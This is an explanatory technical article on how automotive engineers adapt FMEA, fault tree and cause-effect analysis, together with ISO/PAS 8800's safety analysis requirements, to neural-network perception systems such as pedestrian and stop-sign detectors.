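# Adapting FMEA, Fault Tree and Cause-Effect Analysis to Neural Networks in Vehicles

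## How FMEA, fault trees and cause-effect analysis work, and what a neural network changes

Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), fault tree analysis and cause-effect analysis to look for ways a product could endanger people, ideally while the design is still cheap to change. An FMEA is a table that lists each way a part can fail and the consequences that follow. A fault tree is a diagram that starts with one unwanted event and works backward to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Cause-effect analysis is a looser term for any analysis that traces how a root cause leads to an error inside the system and then to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle. Car makers apply such methods to brakes, steering and electronics.

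Engineers developed these methods for parts that wear out, break or contain a design mistake. Many cars now also rely on neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A network can miss a pedestrian even when every chip works and all the code runs as intended. To apply the methods to such a system, an analyst has to decide what counts as a failure, what counts as a cause and where to get the numbers the methods need.

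Automatic emergency braking is a convenient example. A camera and a radar monitor the road ahead. Software determines whether a person is in the car's path and, if so, sends a braking command.

### One row of an FMEA

The US military introduced FMEA in 1949 and Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s, according to Barsalou's *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (2022). American and German manufacturers long required different versions from their suppliers. In 2019 the manufacturers' trade bodies, the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) and the German Association of the Automotive Industry (VDA), published a joint handbook. VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) lists the handbook's seven steps: plan the project, break the product into elements, assign functions to the elements, work out how each function can fail, rate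 the risk, reduce it, and document the result.

The table mainly records chains of cause, failure mode and effect. The failure mode belongs to the element under study, the cause lies one level below it, and the effect appears one level above. The same event can therefore be classified differently depending on which element the analyst is studying. For example, moisture behind a lens is a failure mode to the engineer responsible for the seal and a cause to the engineer responsible for the camera.

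A team analysing the camera might fill in one row like this:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Element and function | Front camera: report pedestrians ahead |
| Failure mode | Pedestrian not detected |
| Effect | The car does not brake and hits the pedestrian |
| Severity (S) | 10 |
| Cause | Moisture gets past the seal and fogs the lens |
| Prevention control | Seal design with a good record in earlier models |
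| Occurrence (O) | 2 |
| Detection control | Humidity test on prototypes |
| Detection (D) | 5 |

Each rating runs from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst, so a high detection rating means the tests would probably not catch the problem. In the draft scales in VDA QMC's *New global FMEA standard* (2018), a severity of 10 is for effects on safe driving or on the health of passengers, other road users or pedestrians. A process FMEA has the same columns, but its rows are the steps of a process, such as welding a bracket. Some engineers now use one for training a network.

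For decades teams multiplied the three ratings into a risk priority number, which can lie anywhere between 1 and 1,000:

RPN = S × O × D = 10 × 2 × 5 = 100

Suppose the same camera also supplies a picture to the dashboard for parking, and a loose connector makes the picture flicker. The team rates this 5 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 5 for detection, so the product is again 100. A team that works down its list by risk priority number has no reason to deal with the failure that kills a pedestrian before the flickering screen. The formula is flawed because it gives all three ratings equal weight. Barsalou gives a starker example, in which ratings of 10, 6 and 2 have a product of 120, and so do ratings of 2, 6 and 10.

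The joint handbook replaces the multiplication with a lookup table called Action Priority. The table gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence, and least to detection, and assigns each combination a priority of High, Medium or Low. High means the team must improve the controls or document why the present ones are adequate. Medium means it should do so, and Low means it could. *Action Priority in new FMEA as factor for Resources Management* (Anackovski, Kuzmanov and Pasic, 2021) reproduces a version of the table in which the fogged lens is Medium and the flickering picture is Low, so the two no longer tie.

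Action Priority also produces some odd rankings. Panyukov, Kozlovskii and colleagues (2022), in *FMEA Risk Analysis on the Basis of Action Priorities*, found that a row with a risk priority number of 54 (ratings 9, 6 and 1) ranks High, while one with 420 (6, 7 and 10) ranks Medium. This happens because Action Priority puts severity first, and they stress that the table ranks the need for action, not the size of the risk.

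In the table, a severity of 9 or 10 combined with an occurrence of 6 or more gives a result of High, whatever the detection rating. The 2018 draft scales reserve occurrence 10 for cases such as the first use of a new technology without operating experience, or operating conditions that vary widely and cannot be reliably predicted. A new pedestrian detector on public roads fits that description fairly well. Unless validation gives the team grounds to lower the occurrence rating, every row in which the neural network could hurt someone is rated High, and the table no longer helps the team decide which to address first.

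The handbook also has a supplement, FMEA-MSR (monitoring and system response), which covers failures that happen while customers are driving the car. It replaces occurrence with the frequency of the cause in the field, and detection with monitoring, which rates how reliably the car or its driver detects the problem and reacts in time. A self-test can detect a dead camera, but it is much harder to detect a failure when the camera works and its software wrongly reports an empty road.

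### A fault tree for the same function

Each row of an FMEA follows one chain of cause and effect. One weakness Barsalou lists is that the method misses failures that need several events at once. Fault trees are designed to analyze such failures. The classic reference is the *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), which grew out of courses for US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff.

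The analyst begins with the unwanted event, called the top event, and asks what could bring it about directly. Gates connect the answers. An event above an OR gate occurs if at least one of the events below it occurs, and an event above an AND gate occurs only if all of them do. (A third kind, the k-out-of-N gate, suits voting schemes, such as two sensors out of three.) The branches end in basic events, which the analyst does not break down further. For a car that parks itself, Schönemann, Winner and colleagues, in *Fault Tree-Based Derivation of Safety Requirements for Automated Driving*, put three branches under an OR gate: sensing, planning and acting. The same division gives a small tree for emergency braking:

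- Top event: the car does not brake for a pedestrian in its path (OR)
  - No sensor branch reports the pedestrian (AND)
    - C: the camera branch misses the pedestrian
    - R: the radar branch misses the pedestrian
  - P: the planning software requests no braking
  - B: the brakes do not carry out the request

A cut set is any set of basic events that together cause the top event. *BFL* (2022), a paper on a logic for fault trees, defines a cut set as minimal if no smaller set inside it is also a cut set. The set {C, R, P} is a cut set but not minimal, because P alone is enough. The minimal cut sets of this tree are {C, R}, {P} and {B}. Even without numbers, they show that a planning or brake failure alone can make the function fail, while a sensing failure takes two misses at the same time.

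Numbers come in if each basic event has a probability. Suppose that in one encounter with a pedestrian the camera branch fails with probability 0.01, the radar branch with 0.02, planning with 0.0001 and the brakes with 0.00001. If the events are independent, probabilities multiply at an AND gate. At an OR gate, one multiplies the probabilities that nothing goes wrong and subtracts the product from 1:

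P(top) = 1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.02) × (1 − 0.0001) × (1 − 0.00001) ≈ 0.00031

That is about three missed brakings in 10,000 encounters. Almost two thirds of the total comes from {C, R}, at 0.0002. The second sensor greatly reduces the total, which would be about 0.01 with the camera alone.

All of that benefit depends on the basic events being independent. Quantitative fault trees normally assume this, and *Fault tree reliability analysis via squarefree polynomials* (2023) gives the usual justification, which is that any dependence between two basic events must have a common cause, and the analyst should add that cause to the tree as a separate event. Suppose that wet snow covers both camera and radar in one encounter in 1,000. Then {snow} is a minimal cut set with a probability of 0.001, more than three times the previous total. This remedy works as long as the analyst can identify the common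 cause. Calculating with dependence whose cause can't be identified is harder, and engineers at BMW worked on that problem for redundant sensors.

### Two chains of cause and effect, and three standards

A collision with a pedestrian can have quite different causes. In one case, a bit flips in the camera computer's memory and the computer outputs an empty list of objects, so the planning software does not brake and the car drives on. In another, the pictures used to train the network contain hardly anyone carrying a large umbrella at night, so the trained network gives such figures low scores. When a woman with an umbrella steps into the road on a wet evening, the network's output contains no pedestrian, and again the planning software does not brake and the car drives on.

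The flipped bit is a fault, an abnormal condition that can make an element fail. On the wet evening, the network instead had a functional insufficiency, a gap in the specification or a limit of performance that can lead to hazardous behaviour without any fault. The umbrella in the dark was the triggering condition, the feature of the scene that activated the insufficiency. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020), a paper by engineers at the supplier Bosch, describes the same sequence. An underlying concern, such as unrepresentative data, produces an insufficiency, and the insufficiency and a "triggering event" together cause a wrong output.

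Car makers have a separate standard for each half of this distinction. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, covers faults in electrical and electronic systems. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Bagschik, Reschka and colleagues, 2018) cites the standard's definition of a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. That definition fits the flipped bit far better than the umbrella. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers functional insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them.

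ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, December 2024) deals specifically with AI elements, such as a trained model. It addresses the risk from output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors in these elements, so it covers both chains. It includes its own causal model and a clause on safety analysis.

### What a perception network does

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer takes in numbers, combines them using adjustable values called weights, and passes the result on. The first layer receives the pixels of a camera image and the last produces the output. A modern network has millions of weights or more, and nobody sets them by hand.

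Training sets the network's weights. Developers collect images, and people usually draw a box around every pedestrian, car and cyclist and record what each one is. These annotations are called labels. The network then processes an image, and a formula called the loss function measures how far its output is from the label. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. If the label is "pedestrian" and the network gave that answer a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; if it gave 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. An algorithm called gradient descent then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. After many passes over the whole dataset, the weights change very little. Developers keep some images, called test data, out of training and use them to estimate how well the network will do on scenes it wasn't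 trained on.

The result is a set of correlations between pixels and labels. For each new image, a typical detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a position, a size and a probability for each class of object. Other software then keeps the boxes whose score exceeds a threshold. A real pedestrian who scores below the threshold is a false negative, and a shadow that scores above it is a false positive. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives, which can also cause harm, since a car that brakes hard for a shadow may be struck from behind. The scores themselves may be unreliable. Willers and colleagues cite research in which common types of network were overconfident and could give arbitrarily high probabilities for inputs far from anything in the training data.

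Schönemann and colleagues divide uncertainty in the sensing stage into three kinds: whether an object exists, its class, and its state (position, size and speed). All three affect the later stages. Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds, and it depends on the object's class because a cyclist moves differently from a pedestrian. Planning then narrows from mission and route to behaviour, to a single manoeuvre, and finally to a trajectory, which is the exact path and speed. In emergency braking, most of this reduces to deciding whether the paths of the car and the person will cross soon enough that the car must brake now. In more automated cars, neural networks may also do the prediction and planning.

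Because of these later stages, a perception error is not by itself a hazard. Willers and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 30 km/h that fails to detect a pedestrian 500 metres away. This error has no consequences, but the usual performance measures count it the same as missing a pedestrian directly in front of the car.

### Where the methods come under strain

The FMEA row and fault tree above handle faults in the ordinary parts of the system, such as fogged lenses and flipped memory bits, equally well whether or not the computer runs a neural network. Problems arise when the element under analysis is the network itself.

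FMEA needs a product that divides into elements, each with its own function. This works down to the level of the network, where the camera supplies images, the network detects objects and the planner chooses a trajectory. Inside the network, individual layers and weights do not have separate functions such as finding legs or recognising umbrellas. Developers can list the layers, but it is not obvious what a "failure" of layer 12 would mean for a pedestrian. An analyst can either treat the whole network as a single element, which leaves the column for causes nearly empty, or divide up something else, such as the steps by which developers made the network.

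It is also hard to predict how the network will fail. "Pedestrian not detected" is easy to write down, but the analysis needs a list of the circumstances in which it happens, and that list is open-ended. Willers and colleagues note that nobody can specify a pedestrian in all varieties, which is a main reason for using a network. Without a full specification, analysts cannot list every departure from it. Rare scenes add to the problem, because there are enormously many of them and test drives encounter few by chance. VDA's *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), a guide to fifteen methods of analysis, acknowledges that for software in general, FMEA covers only the states known at the time and leaves out risks from states that nobody specified or modelled.

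Fault trees need probabilities for their basic events. For a resistor, manufacturers can draw on reliable failure rates. VDA considers that reliable statistics for software errors usually do not exist, and therefore recommends fault trees for software mainly as a qualitative tool. Developers can count a neural network's misses on test data, but the resulting rate depends on the mix of scenes in the test as well as on the network. Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians by day and 2% at night. If one encounter in ten happens at night, the overall miss rate is 0.29%. If half of them do, the same network's miss rate is 1.05%, more than three times as high. The mix also changes over the years as new vehicles and new clothes appear on the street.

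The independence assumption is often reasonable for hardware faults, because camera and radar are different devices and break for different reasons. It is doubtful for insufficiencies. Both sensors face the same scene at the same moment, and a person half hidden behind a parked van is difficult for both to detect. If developers trained the two networks on recordings from the same drives, with labels from the same team, both networks may have the same gap. VDA advises looking for common causes beyond shared power supplies and data buses, in shared development processes and tools, and training data seems to belong on that list. Successive camera images are not independent trials either. A network that misses the woman with the umbrella in one image will quite likely miss her in the next, a thirtieth of a second later.

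The greatest difficulty is finding the causes of a failure. When a conventional braking controller fails, an engineer can trace the fault through the circuit diagram or the code. A neural network's design documents give its layers, loss function and training settings, but nobody can work out from these that the network will have trouble with umbrellas at night. Willers and colleagues conclude that finding the causes of a network's failures is difficult and sometimes infeasible, and that this impedes fault tree analysis and common cause analysis in particular. Their conclusion is a judgement from experience, not an experimental result, and it applies more to the weights than to the data. An analyst can examine several of the root causes they list, including scenes missing from the dataset, poor labels, and test images too similar to the training images. But inspection cannot establish which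 of these shortcomings, if any, made the network miss a particular pedestrian.

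## The safety analysis that ISO/PAS 8800 asks for

An analyst who cannot identify the causes of a miss from a network's weights needs another way to organise the possible causes. Clause 6.7 of ISO/PAS 8800 provides one, a causal model of how functional insufficiencies arise in an AI system. Clause 13 covers the safety analysis itself. Both are short, with about four pages for the causal model and six for the analysis, according to the table of contents.

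ISO sells the 172-page specification for 227 Swiss francs, but the table of contents and introduction are free. The British standards body BSI has published a free worked example, Hawkins (2025), *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, which restates many of the requirements. Its author, Richard Hawkins, is a safety researcher at the University of York and sits on the British committee that mirrors the ISO one. Companies that sell software or advice for complying with the specification have also published summaries. These add detail, but they are vendors' paraphrases and therefore weaker evidence than the introduction or Hawkins's restatement.

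### The causal model

Clause 6.7 has three parts: a cause-and-effect chain, a set of root cause classes, and a classification of errors by their impact on safety. In the introduction, ISO presents the model as a way to derive safety requirements and risk-reduction measures.

The middle link of the chain is the AI error. In *Navigating AI Safety with ISO 8800*, a webinar by a software company and a safety consultancy, Mickle and Nelson say the specification defines AI safety as the absence of unreasonable risk due to AI errors, which come from faults and functional insufficiencies. The flipped memory bit and the woman with the umbrella both lead to the same AI error, a list of objects with no pedestrian in it, and the two chains are identical from there to the collision. A team can therefore analyse the consequences once, but it has to treat the causes separately, because a memory check that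 catches the flipped bit does not prevent the error caused by the umbrella.

Mickle and Nelson name three sources of functional insufficiencies, each with its own clause in the specification. The examples in the right-hand column illustrate these sources for emergency braking.

| Source of the insufficiency | Clause | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 9 | The specification describes adults and children but nobody carrying a large object |
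| Design | 10 | Developers shrink the images to save computing time, so a distant person covers only a few pixels |
| Data | 11 | Test drivers recorded the training scenes mostly on dry days |

These classes can fill the cause column in an FMEA of a neural network. The entries refer to what developers did, not to parts of the network, and they are only candidate causes. A shortage of umbrella pictures is a plausible reason the network missed the woman, but to find out, the team would have to add such pictures, retrain the network and test it again.

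In the definition of AI safety, an insufficiency causes an error, but Mickle and Nelson also describe a functional insufficiency of an AI model as a "systematic safety-related error". For an analysis, it helps to separate the insufficiency, which is a lasting weakness in the model, from the error, which is a wrong output in a particular situation, such as on a wet evening. An FMEA that mixes them will list the same problem as both a failure mode and its own cause.

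Classification by safety impact is needed because many wrong outputs do no harm. Hawkins's example, a network that detects stop signs, shows how hard it is to separate harmful errors from harmless ones. One of its safety requirements is that the network correctly detect a stop sign in 95% of the camera images taken within 80 metres of it. At 50 km/h, a car covers that distance in just under six seconds. A camera taking 30 images a second would record about 170 images in that time, so the network may miss the sign in eight or nine. Those misses are harmless if they are scattered over the approach. But if developers calculate the 95% over a whole test set, a network could also meet the requirement by detecting nineteen out of twenty signs in all their images and the remaining sign in none. Hawkins notes that the system architect can specify how many detections the car needs for each individual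 sign, which would rule out such a network.

### Analysis from test results and from requirements

Clause 13 has one subclause on the scope of the analysis, one on analysis based on test results and one on techniques. The subclause on test results makes sense for neural networks because engineers can identify many of a network's failure modes only after training it. They can start an ordinary FMEA before there is anything to test, since they can work out from a drawing how a seal might leak.

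Hawkins reports a result that such an analysis could start from. The example's developers added increasing amounts of artificial haze to test images to simulate fog. They measured performance as mean average precision, a score between 0 and 1 that combines missed signs, false detections and badly placed boxes, and required at least 0.90. The chosen network met this requirement up to a haze level of 0.5. An analyst could turn that into an FMEA row with "stop sign missed or misplaced" as the failure mode and dense fog as the triggering condition. The row would still lack the visibility in metres that corresponds to a haze level of 0.5, and an occurrence rating, which depends on how often the car will meet fog that thick.

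Tests reveal errors only in the scenes someone chose to test, so a top-down analysis is also needed. Mickle and Nelson reproduce a diagram from clause 13 that shows such an analysis in an AI system. The analyst starts with the breach of a safety requirement, identifies which outputs could cause it, and then looks for what could cause those outputs. Fault trees follow the same logic, which can reveal a dangerous output that no test has yet produced.

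The public information about techniques is second-hand. *Safety of AI/ML Systems in Road Vehicles* (2026), a summary from the engineering software vendor Ansys, gives an open-ended list of techniques that developers can apply or adapt: fault trees, FMEA, STPA, event trees, HAZOP and Bayesian networks.

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, a team applies a set of guide words to each intended output. For a list of pedestrians, "no" suggests a missed person, "more" a person who isn't there, and "late" a detection that comes too late for the car to stop. STPA applies similar questioning to control actions such as the braking command, and Annex E of the specification has a worked example of STPA.

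An event tree runs forward from one initiating event through the safeguards that might stop it. Suppose the camera branch misses a pedestrian, with the probability of 0.01 used in the fault tree earlier. The tree branches on whether the radar reports the person anyway (it fails to in 0.02 of cases) and then on whether the driver brakes in time. If drivers fail to do so one time in ten, the path that ends in a collision has a probability of

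0.01 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.00002

or two in 100,000 encounters. Every number after the first has to be conditional on what came before it. The radar figure must be its miss rate in encounters where the camera has already failed, and the driver figure must apply to encounters where both have. On a dark, wet road both could be much worse than average. A Bayesian network handles this more directly. It is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table of conditional probabilities for each variable, so an analyst can let rain raise the miss rates of camera, radar and driver together.

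All of these methods predate neural networks in cars. A team given only a list of them still has to decide what a detector's failure modes are and where the probabilities come from. The published adaptations are attempts to answer these two questions.

### How deep the analysis must go

The central requirement, as Hawkins restates it, is that developers analyse the outputs of the AI system and, "where reasonably practicable", its architectural elements. This analysis should show whether the system can meet the safety requirements assigned to it in the vehicle-level design. Hawkins lists it among the requirements of the design phase, so developers should do it while they can still change the architecture.

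An analyst can study a network's outputs without knowing what happens inside it. In Hawkins's example, the car keeps a database of surrounding objects, and a wrong detection can leave out a real object, add one that doesn't exist, or record one in the wrong place. An analyst can treat each of these errors as a failure mode and trace its effects through the database and the decision software to the car's behaviour. Ansys describes the same approach for its own tools, where engineers tailor FMEA, fault trees and STPA to AI errors while treating the AI component as a black box.

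Only the part of the requirement about analysing the internal architecture is qualified. British safety law qualifies an employer's duty to reduce risk in almost the same words, and courts there have read them to mean that an employer may leave out a measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If a safety assessor read the specification the same way, a team that skipped the architecture would have to argue that analysing it was impossible or pointless.

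The strength of that argument depends on which element the team wants to skip. Hawkins divides the stop sign system into three functions. Pre-processing evens out the light levels, removes sensor noise and resizes the image, and it may reject an image that is too dark or comes from a damaged camera. The next function draws boxes around objects, and the last assigns each box a class. An FMEA of pre-processing is clearly practicable, because it has its own job and its own ways to fail. For instance, it could let through an image it should have rejected, or blur a distant sign while removing noise.

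The other two functions are harder to separate. Hawkins calls the division conceptual, and the example uses a YOLO ("you only look once") network, a detector that predicts boxes and classes in a single pass. An analyst can still write one row for "wrong box" and another for "wrong class", because both errors are visible in the output, but the network has no separate elements to which those rows could belong. It contains only layers, which have no separate functions to analyse, so a team can reasonably stop at the boundary of the trained network. Stopping sooner, for example by treating pre-processing, network and object database as a single element, would be hard to justify. If the system contains several networks, such as one that detects objects and another that tracks them, each has its own outputs for the team to analyse.

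Annex F covers the closely related problem of identifying software units in systems based on neural networks. It is three pages long and informative, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements. Identifying units matters because ISO 26262 has detailed rules for designing and testing them. A software unit is the smallest component that developers can test separately, typically a function or a small module in ordinary code. Annex G of ISO's August 2024 draft also had a passage on finding the units of an AI architecture, as part of a discussion of qualitative and quantitative architecture analysis.

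A unit of a neural network could be the code for one type of layer, a block of trained layers, or the whole trained network. Developers can easily test the layer code because they know what the arithmetic should give, but correct arithmetic doesn't show whether the network finds pedestrians. They can also run a block of trained layers separately, but its output is a grid of numbers, and nobody can specify what those numbers should be for a given street scene. People can compare the whole network's output with a label. The small units are therefore useful for faults in the code, while the whole network is the sensible unit for insufficiencies.

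An analysis that stops at the network's boundary can show that a missed pedestrian leads to a collision and under which conditions misses are frequent, but it cannot trace a miss back through the layers to its cause. The search for causes therefore has to move to the development process. The specification provides for this mainly through a separate safety analysis of the datasets under clause 11.

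### From findings to requirements

Developers use the results of the analysis to revise the requirements. In the workflow that Mickle and Nelson describe, developers begin the first round with the definition of the AI system and the safety requirements assigned to it, and later rounds with the safety analysis reports and experience from cars on the road. They then refine existing requirements or derive new ones, and tell the team responsible for the surrounding system about any insufficiencies they find.

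A traceability rule connects this loop to the causal model. According to Hawkins, every refined requirement must trace either to an assigned safety requirement, an assumption or a critical scenario, or to a factor or root cause behind a functional insufficiency and its triggering conditions. Developers must also justify why meeting the refined requirement would help. In the umbrella example, an analyst might trace the misses to the training data and require a minimum number of night scenes with umbrellas. A reviewer could then ask for evidence that this number is enough.

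More data will not solve every problem. Developers must tell the team responsible for the surrounding system if the AI system does not fully meet its safety requirements, or meets them only for part of its input space, the range of inputs it is supposed to handle. The haze result is an example of the second situation. Hawkins suggests that such a finding could lead to new design or data measures, or to a renegotiation so that the system has to operate only up to a certain level of fog. Renegotiation leaves the network unchanged, so the safety gain depends entirely on the car recognising when the fog is too thick.

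Requirements that contain probabilities are harder to verify. Mickle and Nelson give the example of a target that two consecutive misses of a nearby pedestrian occur with a probability below one in a million per hour of driving. They explain that this probability may not be computable for machine learning because the input space is too complex. Testing is not much help either, because showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per million hours would take about three million hours of test driving without a single such event, and that driving would have to resemble customers' driving. In their example, the developers therefore replace the target with two requirements that they can check: no two consecutive misses occur during a stated amount of driving, and the evidence includes a sufficient diversity of pedestrians. Meeting both makes it more plausible that the original target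 holds, but does not provide the probability required for a basic event in a fault tree.

### What the specification leaves to others

ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover vehicle-level hazard and risk analysis, which ISO assigns to ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and more specialised standards. The top event of the fault tree and the severity ratings in the FMEA therefore come from analyses done under those standards, and any mistakes in them carry over into the analysis of the AI system.

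These outside analyses can also determine whether anyone examines a network closely. Under ISO 26262, analysts rate a hazardous event by severity, exposure and controllability. They label low combinations QM, for quality management, which brings no special safety requirements. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) works through a case at the chip maker Qualcomm, involving a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If the perception software wrongly judges a road to be suitable, drivers may let go when they still need to steer.

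In their ISO 26262 analysis, Abbaspour and colleagues labelled this event QM because the driver remains responsible. They nevertheless rated both severity and controllability 2, and ISO 21448 calls for a further look at the remaining risk when both ratings are above zero. They then used a cause tree to show how a hidden learning problem in the network could contribute, and added a requirement for diverse ways of sensing whether the car is inside its operational design domain. They assumed for the sake of the example that the remaining risk was too high. The case shows that a team can miss a dangerous network by relying on the QM label, but not how often this happens.

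*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), which describes the framework behind BMW's automated driving system, objects that ISO/PAS 8800 presupposes a breakdown of the acceptable vehicle-level risk into performance targets for the AI component. According to the paper, no such breakdown exists for Level 3 systems, where the car drives itself but a human must take over on request.

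ISO states in the introduction that AI has too many applications and is changing too quickly for the document to give detailed requirements on the process or product characteristics that would make the remaining risk acceptably low. Each project has to build its own assurance argument, a structured case with evidence that its AI elements are safe enough. Hawkins's example builds such an argument in stages, from requirements through data and training to verification, but it has no chapter on safety analysis and no FMEA or fault tree that another team could copy.

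Annexes in two other standards overlap with ISO/PAS 8800. *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) gives their titles as "Implications for Machine Learning" (Annex D.2 of ISO 21448) and "Safety and cybersecurity for AI – application to automated driving systems" (Annex B of ISO/TS 5083). According to ISO, ISO/PAS 8800 harmonises the concepts of both and adds guidance on machine learning requirements, safety analyses and evidence. Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. It was still in preparation when ISO/PAS 8800 appeared, and ISO published it in April 2025 as part of *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*.

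The documents differ in scope. BSI's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* gives the scope of ISO/TS 5083 as Level 3 and Level 4 features. At Level 4, the car needs no human to take over within its operational design domain. ISO 21448 covers emergency braking in a car with a human driver, but ISO/TS 5083 does not. ISO gives an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance as an example of a system that only ISO/PAS 8800 covers.

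### The revision under way

ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, a provisional kind of ISO document, and ISO marked it for revision on 10 February 2026. The committee dropped plans for two new parts in the same provisional form and is now working on a full International Standard to replace ISO/PAS 8800. On 7 October 2026, the committee registered Part 1 (definitions and concepts) and Part 2 (general requirements) of *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*.

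The new scope statements refer to risk from "AI errors", whereas the 2024 text listed output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. Part 2 will contain requirements that do not depend on the AI technology or the application, and ISO leaves refinements for particular methods, such as machine learning, to later parts. Detailed rules for an FMEA of a neural network would presumably belong in one of those later parts. Worked examples may come sooner, since the German standards body lists two technical reports on which work began on 2 June 2026, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*.

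## A stop sign detector: tracing errors back to the training data

The BSI use case by Hawkins links the requirement that a car must not miss stop signs, step by step, to rules for the people who label its training images. An analyst can follow these links backward from an error on the road to a gap in the data, though some links are stronger than others.

### Three errors, three requirements

The example car drives itself, and each of the detector's three possible errors can be dangerous. A missed stop sign can send the car into a junction at speed. If the detector mistakes a tree or an advertising board for a stop sign, the car may brake for no reason and be hit from behind. Locating a sign in the wrong place can have a similar result, for instance when a car on the main carriageway of a motorway stops for a sign meant for traffic leaving it.

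| Error | Safety requirement |
|---|---|
| Sign missed | Detect stop signs on the planned path in 95% of frames taken within 80 metres of one |
| Sign added | Report a nonexistent stop sign with a probability below 1% per frame |
| Sign misplaced | Place each stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position |

The limit on missed signs is based on the number of misses per 1,000 miles that the vehicle-level analysis allows. Hawkins gives no figure. If the analysis allowed one miss, and the car passed 50 stop signs in 1,000 miles, the probability of missing each sign could be at most 2%. Converting that probability to the figure of 95% of frames requires the camera's frame rate and the number of detections the decision software needs before it acts. The 80-metre distance depends on the car's top speed and its braking on a bad road.

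The BSI text words the limit on false detections ambiguously, so the table follows the clearer version in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), which uses the same example. Even this version is lenient enough that a detector running at 30 frames a second could report 18 nonexistent signs a minute and still comply. The decision software therefore has to ignore reports that do not persist, but an advertising board stays in view for many frames, so false reports caused by it may persist too.

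### One score for all three errors

Developers cannot train a network directly on these three requirements, so Hawkins combines them into a minimum mean average precision of 0.90 for stop signs. The network must also reach this score across listed levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign.

To calculate average precision, developers lower the detection threshold step by step. At each step they record recall, the share of real signs that the detector finds, and precision, the share of its detections that are correct. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the labelled box enough, as measured by intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Mean average precision is usually an average over classes, so developers have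 to calculate the score for stop signs separately. Otherwise, good results on speed lim- signs could offset poor ones on stop signs.

Two detectors with different faults can have the same average precision. Suppose one finds 90% of the stop signs with no false detections and never finds the rest. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.9, so its average precision is 0.90. Another finds every sign, but one in ten of its detections is false at every threshold, so its average precision is also 0.90 and both detectors pass. Yet if all the test images show signs within 80 metres, the first detector breaches the requirement to detect 95% of them. If a team retrained the second detector and ended up with the first, the score would not change, although the car would now miss stop signs.

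The overlap score is also a poor measure of position. Suppose a stop sign 80 metres away is 20 pixels wide and high, and the software estimates distance from the size of the box. A box 21 pixels wide and high can have an overlap of 0.91 with the correct one, which would normally count as a good detection. But the estimated distance would be 76 metres, an error more than three times the permitted 1.2 metres. Hawkins asks developers to show that any box with too little overlap to pass also violates the distance limit. Safety depends on the converse, that any box that violates the distance limit also has too little overlap to pass.

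Paterson and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that a single threshold can rarely define safe performance. When they choose among trained networks, they compare missed signs and false detections separately. A team could do the same at every stage by setting a limit for each of the three errors, in addition to using the combined score. An FMEA needs the separate figures anyway, because each error is a separate failure mode.

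### What a dataset safety analysis has to find

ISO devotes about six pages, in subclause 11.4.3, to dataset safety analysis. In Hawkins's restatement, developers must identify potential dataset insufficiencies, find their root causes, and determine whether they could violate the AI safety requirements. The dataset requirements must specify countermeasures that prevent or mitigate these insufficiencies, and must be traceable to the AI safety requirements.

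For example, a dataset might contain too few images of heavy rain. The root cause could be a recording schedule concentrated in summer, and the possible violation is a missed stop sign in a downpour. Adding rainy images would mitigate the insufficiency, but the analysis has to reach the root cause because changing the schedule would prevent the same insufficiency in the next dataset. A process FMEA looks for such causes in the steps of collecting and labelling data.

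The analysis is most useful early in a project. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) point out in *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles* that developers who discover late that their data are inadequate have to collect new data, retrain the network and verify it again, which takes far longer than rewriting code.

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, a 2025 paper by Abbaspour, Patil and other engineers at Qualcomm, reports that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends analysing a dataset at three stages: when developers write its requirements, when they design it and when they build it. The paper suggests HAZOP and STPA for the first two stages and fault trees and FMEA for the last two. In HAZOP, for instance, an analyst applies the guide word "no" to "pedestrians at night" and asks whether the dataset has any. The paper compares the methods' strengths and weaknesses but does not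 work through an analysis with any of them.

They also list nine properties that analysts can check for: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Hawkins uses four criteria: accuracy, completeness, relevance and balance. The first two are also among the nine, and relevance is close to representativeness. Balance concerns the number of images per class.

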